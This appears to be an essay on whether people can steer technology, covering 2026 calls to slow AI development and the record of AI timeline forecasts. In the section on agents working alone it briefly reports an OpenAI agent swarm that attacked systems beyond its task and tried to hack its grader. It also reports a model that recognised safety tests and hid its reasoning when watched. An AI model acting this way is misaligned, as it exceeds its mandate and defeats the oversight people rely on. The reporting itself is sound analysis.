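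Even a sustained explosion in AI research might not produce machines that can do nearly all intellectual work. The loop depends on AI's ability to improve algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this ability could accelerate while abilities that matter to the rest of the economy do not, perhaps for lack of data. Robin Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, traces this to an old dispute about whether intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning or many particular skills. If it is mostly general, machines that become superhuman at AI research should soon learn other work. Hanson doubts this, noting that AI has improved much faster at mathematics and programming than at most jobs. If he is right, developers would still have to teach AI most other work separately, however fast AI research became.

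## Whether people still steer technology: theories and cases

The models of automated research estimate how fast progress could go if everybody kept pursuing it. None of them includes a government that bans a technology or a company that decides to wait. Whether people can choose not to pursue a technology is an older question, and scholars have given very different answers.

### Theories in which technology sets its own course

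In *La Technique* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society*, Ellul used "technique" for any method that people design to be efficient, including advertising and management as well as machinery. He thought its growth had escaped human choice. Once people can measure which method works best, they hardly choose at all, because anyone who keeps a worse one loses to competitors who switch, a process he called automatism. He also described technique as self-augmenting: thousands of people make small improvements in their own work, and no single person is essential. Each improvement makes others possible in distant fields, and many create problems that call for more technique, as cars created a need for traffic lights and crash barriers. Ellul expected technique to grow in a geometric progression, which has a constant growth rate, so even his theory doesn't imply acceleration in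 the strict sense of a rising rate.

Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for the way large organisations change their goals to suit the means they already have. A large technical organisation has expensive equipment and specialised staff, and it runs efficiently only if its supplies, sales and regulations are predictable. It therefore tries to control its markets, influence its regulators and stimulate demand for what it makes. When a project ends, it looks for a new mission that will employ the same people and machines. Winner saw examples in space projects. But he criticised Ellul for ignoring human agency, and regarded technology as only semiautonomous. He thought people had let it drift by overlooking the political choices it involves.

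The writer Kevin Kelly offered a more cheerful version in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He used the name "technium" for the interconnected system of tools, ideas and institutions, which builds on itself because inventors use existing tools to make new ones. Kelly thought the laws of physics, the accidents of history and human choice all shape it. Physics limits which designs work, and each invention needs earlier ones, so nobody could have had electric lighting before generators. He argued that the broad sequence of inventions is therefore almost fixed, though people can influence their timing and details. By "wants", Kelly meant only that technology has a tendency. He gave human choice a larger role than Smart, who called people catalysts.

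Ellul's theory would be in doubt if societies often rejected a more efficient technology and prospered anyway. Kelly's theory is harder to refute because a technology that hasn't arrived may still arrive later.

### Accounts that leave the choice with people

In the 1980s, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker founded an approach called the social construction of technology. They argued that different groups see different problems in the same machine, and that its design settles only when the groups that matter stop disagreeing. Their best-known case is the bicycle. Athletic young men found the high-wheeled model of the 1870s excitingly fast, while many women and older men considered it dangerous. When makers introduced air-filled tyres to reduce vibration, sporting cyclists saw no need for them and thought them ugly. These cyclists accepted the tyres as a way to go faster after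 riders using them began to win races.

On this account, the modern low-wheeled bicycle became standard because people came to think of cycling as transport, not because of any internal drive for efficiency. The tyre fits this account less well. People had decided to hold races, but physics determined which tyre won them, and the losers switched to it, much as Ellul would have expected.

Another defense of Ellul, by the philosopher Wha-Chul Son in the encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology*, is that the history of the bicycle is irrelevant because Ellul was writing about the movement of the whole technical system and allowed for variation in its parts. But if every technology that people have shaped counts as superficial variation, no case could refute Ellul. A fairer test is whether people can stop or slow a technology that offers somebody a large advantage.

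The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between the two sides. In *Networks of Power* (1983), he compared how Chicago, Berlin and London built their electricity systems. The engineers had much the same equipment, but London's local politics preserved dozens of small suppliers, while one company came to dominate Chicago. Hughes argued that society shapes a system most when it is young. Later the system acquires what he called technological momentum, as investors, trained staff, factories and regulators come to depend on it.

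Hughes's example of momentum was the German chemical company BASF, which built huge high-pressure plants to make nitrogen compounds during the First World War. Afterwards its engineers looked for other uses for their skills, and moved on to methanol and then to petrol made from coal. The petrol cost far more than imported petrol, so the firm, by then part of IG Farben, needed a government to guarantee its sales, and in 1933 the Nazi government agreed to do so. This is very close to reverse adaptation, but Hughes thought a big enough shock could redirect even a mature system, as the oil price rises of the 1970s did when they pushed American carmakers towards smaller cars.

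### Inventions that several people made at once

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for the telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that the supply of talent changes little between generations, so an invention's date depends mainly on when its ingredients become available, rather than on one person's genius.

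The list doesn't show how common such coincidences are, because it leaves out inventions that only one person made. Some of its entries also lump together rather different devices. The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone would produce many coincidences. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, 184 get two and 80 get three or more. About 42% of the apples that get a hand therefore get more than one. The sociologist Robert Merton's later list of multiple discoveries has similar proportions. But more than a third of the apples go unpicked, so frequent coincidences don't prove that every possible invention gets made promptly.

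Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor can hold a technology back, but much weaker evidence that a society can't. Rival inventors usually shared the same science and hoped to sell to the same customers, and a government can change what researchers have money to study and restrict the use of technologies that already exist.

### A race that outlasted its rival

Races seem to offer stronger support for technological autonomy, because each side feels compelled to continue. American and British leaders began work on the atomic bomb partly because they feared Germany would build one first. By late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but his colleagues kept working, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

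The race can't explain those last months, since the rival had dropped out. Momentum and reverse adaptation explain them better: the project had laboratories, factories and a staff of over 100,000, and the war with Japan gave it another purpose. Identifiable people still decided to continue, and they could have stopped, though by then that had become unlikely.

### Technologies that people stopped or slowed

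Human reproductive cloning is the clearest case of restraint. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, the only live birth from 277 reconstructed eggs. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported that they had cloned monkeys by the same basic method. Nobody has produced good evidence of a cloned human baby. Research on animals continued while almost nobody tried to clone people, which counts against von Neumann's view that people can't suppress one technology without giving up progress in general. But human cloning is easy to refuse because few people want it, the risks to the child are obvious, and a country that forgoes it loses nothing to its rivals.

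The halt to supersonic passenger flight is weaker evidence that people steer technology than it looks. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and regulators banned civil supersonic flights over American land in 1973 because of the noise. The Anglo-French Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel that only 14 entered airline service. Ellul could reply that an inefficient technique lost, as his theory predicts. The halt may also not be permanent, since President Donald Trump ordered regulators in 2025 to lift the ban and companies are developing new aircraft.

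Nuclear power is a better test of Ellul's theory, because neighbouring countries with access to the same reactors made opposite choices. Austria finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, then voted narrowly in 1978 not to switch it on, and it has never run. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023 while they still worked. France gets around two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Politics explains much more of this pattern than engineering. Still, none of these decisions stopped nuclear power worldwide, and some decisions to abandon it didn't last. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, but their government later dropped the plan.

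Kelly reviewed historical bans and concluded that prohibition only postpones a technology. Many bans have failed, but his conclusion can't be refuted, because any ban still in force could end later. He also understates how much a delay matters. Thirty years is long enough for people to learn about a technology's dangers or develop an alternative. Delays also affect forecasts. A prediction of routine supersonic travel by 1990 would be off by 45 years even if it arrives in 2035.

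In these cases, the countries that held back gave up little. Austria could import electricity, and no country has fallen behind a rival for lack of human cloning. Restraint is much harder when a rival could gain a lasting advantage, as many people expect with AI.

### The 2026 calls to slow AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research could advance AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

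Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

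His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, but he did not propose to stop training models.

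The heads of several rival companies agreed with Dario Amodei, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted that safety work would slow progress. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported deliberate pacing but objected to a handful of companies controlling it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that each company is already responsible for making its own models safe and faces enough legal liability to do so. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, thought market forces were sufficient.

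Trump also refused. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports his warning that the United States could not afford to surrender its lead over China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's state-run Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

Many critics questioned Amodei's motives. The investor Michael Burry pointed out that slower development would protect the leading companies from competitors who were catching up. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports that Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, supported outside evaluations but opposed any limits negotiated by the leading companies themselves. These are good reasons to be careful about who writes the rules, but they don't settle whether the danger is real, because a company can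 profit from a true warning. Huang also has a financial interest in the debate, since his company would lose sales if its customers slowed down.

### How rivals get stuck in a race nobody wants

If so many leaders favour a slower pace, it seems odd that they need help slowing down. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, made this objection in a post quoted in Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. He argued that if the companies don't want superintelligence to exist, they can simply agree not to make it.

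80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains why a company might want a general slowdown and still refuse to go first. Each week that it holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are invented, and show how good each outcome is for one company:

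| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3 | 1 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 2 |

The company does better by racing whether the rival slows (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if they had slowed together. The race continues even though nobody wants it, and this explanation doesn't require technology to have a will of its own. Anyone who can change the payoffs can change the result. For example, a fine of 2 for racing changes the bottom row to 2 and 0, which makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does.

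The leaders may be in a slightly different game. If a company is so worried about catastrophe that racing alone is worth only 2.5 to it, it would prefer to slow down as long as its rival did too. With the other numbers unchanged, it should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Mistrust is the obstacle in this version, and inspectors who could confirm that the rival had slowed might be enough to remove it. Pessimism alone can also keep the race going. Joe Benton, a former Anthropic employee quoted in AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), described safety researchers who stay because they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they leave.

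Whether Amodei's evaluators could work depends on the companies' incentives. Amodei models the evaluators on bank supervisors, but the critic David Karpf (2026) notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. If a company gains by racing even when it knows its rivals have slowed, Karpf is right and monitoring alone will fail. Amodei has since argued that voluntary measures are not enough.

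Sacks's simple agreement also has practical problems. If two companies slowed down, a third could overtake them. American competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing on limits, so Amodei asked for legal waivers. Altman didn't think the companies needed to wait for a waiver before starting work on safety, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, so a company can pause alone, at least for a short time.

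### What has followed

On 29 September, six technology executives, including Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang, signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, it calls for internal controls, a company team to check them, an outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. That is probably why people who had rejected a slowdown could sign it.

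*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. A revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would treat recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

In November, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. This doesn't show that Amodei's call failed, because METR compared earlier years with the period since October 2025, most of which came before his essay.

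On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. Amodei wants a law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than their predecessors, with an exemption for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

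How much progress the company loses during such a wait depends on how much the new model would have sped up its research. If the model would make research 10% faster, the company loses 1.4 days of progress at the old pace in a 14-day wait and nine days in a 90-day wait. If it would double the speed, the losses are 14 and 90 days. The rule therefore slows ordinary improvements little and a sudden leap more, which is roughly what a limit on self-improvement should do, although a 14-day wait slows progress very little in either case.

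Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original training date or the new one. The company had also told investors in October it was delaying the training by more than a month, and it released new Claude models in September and November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which will make up some of the lost time.

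Others consider the plan far too weak. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants the United States to pause quickly and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown.

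ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that lead at six to seven months. It would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. Slowing American companies would therefore slow Chinese ones too. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait longer for models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead more, but probably wouldn't eliminate it. If these estimates are right, the race with China is a weaker reason to reject a modest slowdown than Trump assumes. Lifland's difficulty remains, because a slowdown lasting many years would outlast any lead of this size.

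By early December, companies had delayed their own work by a matter of weeks, and no outside body had made any of them go slower. Less than three months is too short to conclude that no outside body can slow them, since campaigners against nuclear power and supersonic aircraft needed years to succeed.

### Letting agents work alone

Machines are becoming more autonomous, whatever happens to the pace of development. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

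Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, measured how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked before it stopped or its user stepped in. A typical stretch lasted less than a minute, but the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

The study also found that new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently switched from checking every step in advance to watching for trouble. The data cover one company's product, predate its more recent models, and don't measure how many mistakes users missed.

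People who delegate a task still have control if they chose its goal, can find out what the agent is doing, and can stop or redirect it. A taxi passenger, for example, controls the destination even though the driver does all the steering. An agent that works alone for ten hours within its instructions is therefore less worrying than one that breaks them in the first minute. OpenAI's swarm broke its instructions by attacking targets outside its task and trying to hack the program that was grading it, so the people in charge had lost control of what it was doing, at least for a time.

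Control also depends on good information, which is becoming harder to get. 80,000 Hours reports that the model Astra recognized safety tests as tests about half the time. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

People can also keep the power to stop an agent but depend on the agent too much to use it. If a company's agents write most of its code and few employees still understand that code, switching the agents off would halt the company's work while its competitors carried on. Its managers would probably keep the agents running and adjust their plans to what the agents do well, much as Winner's theory of reverse adaptation would predict.

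## Forecasts of human-level machines and how they fared

Forecasters of human-level machines usually assume that nobody will slow development much. The oldest method of turning a trend into a date leaves out such choices entirely. The forecaster estimates how much computing a brain does, extends the falling cost of computing, and finds the year when a machine that powerful becomes affordable.

### From a retina to a date

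The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a worked example in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robots already had programs that did a similar job.

1. The optic nerve carries about a million signals, each marking an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina refreshes them about ten times a second.
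2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS.
4. Humanlike machines make economic sense only once they cost less than people, which Moravec took to mean about $1,000 for the "brain".

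Moravec put the power available to a typical AI program in 1998 at 500 MIPS. If $1,000 bought about that much, computers at that price had to become 200,000 times more powerful, which takes between 17 and 18 doublings. He thought computing power was doubling every year by then, after doubling every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that. Yearly doublings would reach the target by 2016, 18-month doublings in 2024 and two-year doublings in 2033. He predicted that suitable hardware would arrive in the 2020s and be in home computers before 2030.

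If the brain did ten times as much computing as Moravec thought, the hardware to match it would arrive only five years later, at 18 months per doubling. But he had no good way to check his assumption that the rest of the brain computes as much per cubic centimetre as the retina. In support, he cited Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated it at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. One three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the comparison hardly tests his estimate.

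### The step from hardware to software

A machine as powerful as a brain still needs the right software to act intelligently. Moravec argued that the software would follow the hardware. Vision programs had already improved as computers did. They could track a white line with 1 MIPS and follow a road with 100 MIPS. He also blamed AI's slow progress from 1960 to 1990 on a shortage of computing power. Computers improved a hundred-thousandfold over that period, but AI researchers' budgets shrank, and in 1990 they were still working with about 1 MIPS.

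Hans Moravec's evidence went up only to about 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of the computing power he estimated for the brain. In *Rise of the Robots*, he accepted that roboticists still had to program general-purpose computers to match a brain that evolution had specialised for particular jobs.

Other forecasters often skipped this step. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) calls such forecasts the "Moore's law hence AI" type. It distinguishes grind, which is steady work whose duration people can estimate fairly well, from insight, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. The paper notes that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such problems. A brain calculation gives a date for human-level machines only if all the remaining work is grind.

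### The old dates in December 2026

Moravec's hardware date has held up well for processing speed but not for memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, which is about $1,000 in 1998 money. It can do about 105 trillion simple calculations a second, roughly equal to 100 million MIPS. It reaches that speed only when it does the same operation on many numbers at once, so the comparison overstates its power. Moravec expected a humanlike machine to need 100 million megabytes of memory, allowing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections. The card has about 32,000 megabytes, too few by a factor of 3,000.

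His date held up better than his reasons. He thought the doubling time might shrink further, with help from components that exploit quantum interference. Instead, computing costs began to fall more slowly, and chips still use transistors. The forecast still held up because it left plenty of room for a slowdown. Yearly doublings would have reached the target ten years ago.

Moravec was also wrong about who would build AI first. He thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to replicate one human when hiring a person was cheap, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. AI companies have spent far more than that on computing for a single model, because millions of people can use the result. In the same article, Moravec predicted that factories would train robot software on big computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy it. He was right,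 although the ratio turned out to be far higher.

He deserves credit for expecting AI progress to depend on computing power. At the time, many experienced AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within decades and thought a few centuries more believable.

Moravec compared advancing computers to a flood that had covered arithmetic, was reaching chess and theorem proving, and would cover the last peaks of human ability within another half century, or by about 2048. He counted social interaction and hand-eye coordination among those peaks. Progress on the two has been uneven, since machines now converse fluently but still struggle to fold laundry as fast as a person.

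Vinge also used the trend in hardware to forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising for thirty years that AI was thirty years away. A 25-year window is fairly easy to hit, but Vinge's forecast is still open, because machines now beat people at many tasks but not at everything, and the window has four years left.

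The abstract of the same essay, in the version titled *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), predicts that the "technological means" to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, by 2023. This claim is harder to score. Vinge was right about the means if companies reach superhuman intelligence by scaling up the methods of 2023, but wrong if they need a new idea.

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge chats by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. A machine has already passed an easy version: Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's 2002 bet on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires interviews lasting two hours each, and it is still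 unsettled.

The date looks good, but a machine could pass even the longer test without being able to do most people's jobs, which involve months of work rather than two hours of talk. Kurzweil himself doesn't expect the singularity until about 2045. Fluent conversation came from training large neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing. Cheap computing made this possible, but no one could have told from a curve of computing costs that the method would work.

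### Do people predict what they hope to live to see?

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. They reduced each of these to a single year, usually the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. They wanted to test a popular suspicion, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death.

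They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12, or 22%, put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That counts against the law as stated, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that people like to predict things they will live to see. A 30-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years expects to see it, even though that date is decades before their expected death.

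Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Experts placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of 62 predictions, and non-experts did so in 13 of 33. Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure weak evidence that experts habitually predict AI in about twenty years. They were more troubled that experts and non-experts gave such similar answers, and that 15 predictions which had already failed showed the same pattern.

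Fifteen failures are too few to prove much. The sheer disagreement among experts is harder to explain away: their dates were often fifty years apart, so most of them had to be badly wrong whatever happened. Armstrong and Sotala blame a lack of feedback. People become good at predicting things when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody had ever seen a human-level machine arrive. (The habit of saying "twenty years" may yet pay off by luck, since anyone who said it in 2010 was naming 2030.)

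Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five predictions closely, including those in a 1999 book by Kurzweil. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgment. Moravec's hardware forecast fits that conclusion. But a model can also produce a precise date that is wrong, as von Foerster's did for when the population would become infinite.

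### What AI researchers expected

Surveys avoid the bias towards people who like making predictions in public, though researchers can still decline to answer. AI Impacts asked AI researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 participants.

For one survey question, researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date by which they gave this a 50% chance barely moved between the first two surveys, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, little more than a year after the second, it fell to 2047. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between those two surveys. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

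AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation. The date given a 50% chance fell from 2164 to 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Yet the 2023 answers to the two questions were 69 years apart, so the wording of the question mattered more than the year it was asked.

The medians also depend on analysts' choices. Researchers state only a few points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment.

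Researchers have already greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

### Too slow on tests, too early on jobs

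In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to make forecasts. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of their shorter-term questions about AI, climate, war and pandemics had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

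Both groups underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Median forecasts were also low for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which notes that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average, but says AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

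In most of Todd's other comparisons, too, progress was faster than forecast. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd attributes some of his own errors to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

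Bold public predictions have erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scored four of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026 as misses. These include claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the loudest claims, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

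Forecasters can make both kinds of error. Models have improved quickly on tests, but the tests turned out to demand less than a job does. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now. So someone who predicted that models would reach a mathematics benchmark three years later than they did has not necessarily predicted human-level machines three years too late. The Forecasting Research Institute asks in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* how accuracy over a few years relates to accuracy over longer periods. It will need answers to its 2030 questions to find out.

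Even careful survey results are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that 23% of its members would say in 2030 that "rapid" best described AI progress. The figure looked like the probability of rapid progress by 2030. The institute changed its wording after critics objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

### Current forecasts

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, use different definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Legg forecasts "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the kinds of mental tasks people typically can. Digg reported that his latest estimate gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026).

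Hassabis defines AGI as human-level ability across a broad range of mental skills. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes his proposed "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only the science of 1911 would have to come up with general relativity, which few people could do. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, that by May 2026 he expected it in about 2030, and that he has since shortened his estimate to two to three years. In April he still listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. He has also admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments pay attention.

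The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. He thinks AI could match the best AI researchers sooner, in a couple of years or possibly a couple of months, according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement will set*.

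The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives dates for both, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much.

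Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. He discusses his forecasts with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Typical human mental tasks | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | Broad range of human mental abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Patel | Best experts in every field | By 2030 |
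| AI Futures Project | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | Better than any expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times. It published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. By the end of that year Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", and the group's model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November the group returned to 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Its most aggressive earlier forecast, made less than three months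 before, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up from AI as large as the one the group now infers from that report.

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but such large swings suggest all of these dates are fragile. Zvi, who puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, complains that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier and that some are now overreacting.

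### Different targets and different views of acceleration

Some of the spread comes from forecasters predicting different things. Legg and Hassabis could both be right if machines reach typical human ability in 2027 and the broader kind a year or two later. The 2023 survey shows how much the choice of target can affect forecasts, even within the same group of people.

A model can also contain a threshold that is easy to miss. To forecast when AI could replace a company's programmers, the AI Futures Project chose a time horizon it considered long enough and extended METR's trend to that point. This is Moravec's method with task length in place of computing power. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated at the time that horizons were doubling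 every four months, so that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The group has since acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

The same forecast depends heavily on acceleration. Going from Opus 4.6's one-hour horizon at 80% success to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings. At four months each, that is 44 months, which leads to late 2029. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, which is possible from these figures only if the doubling time shrinks along the way.

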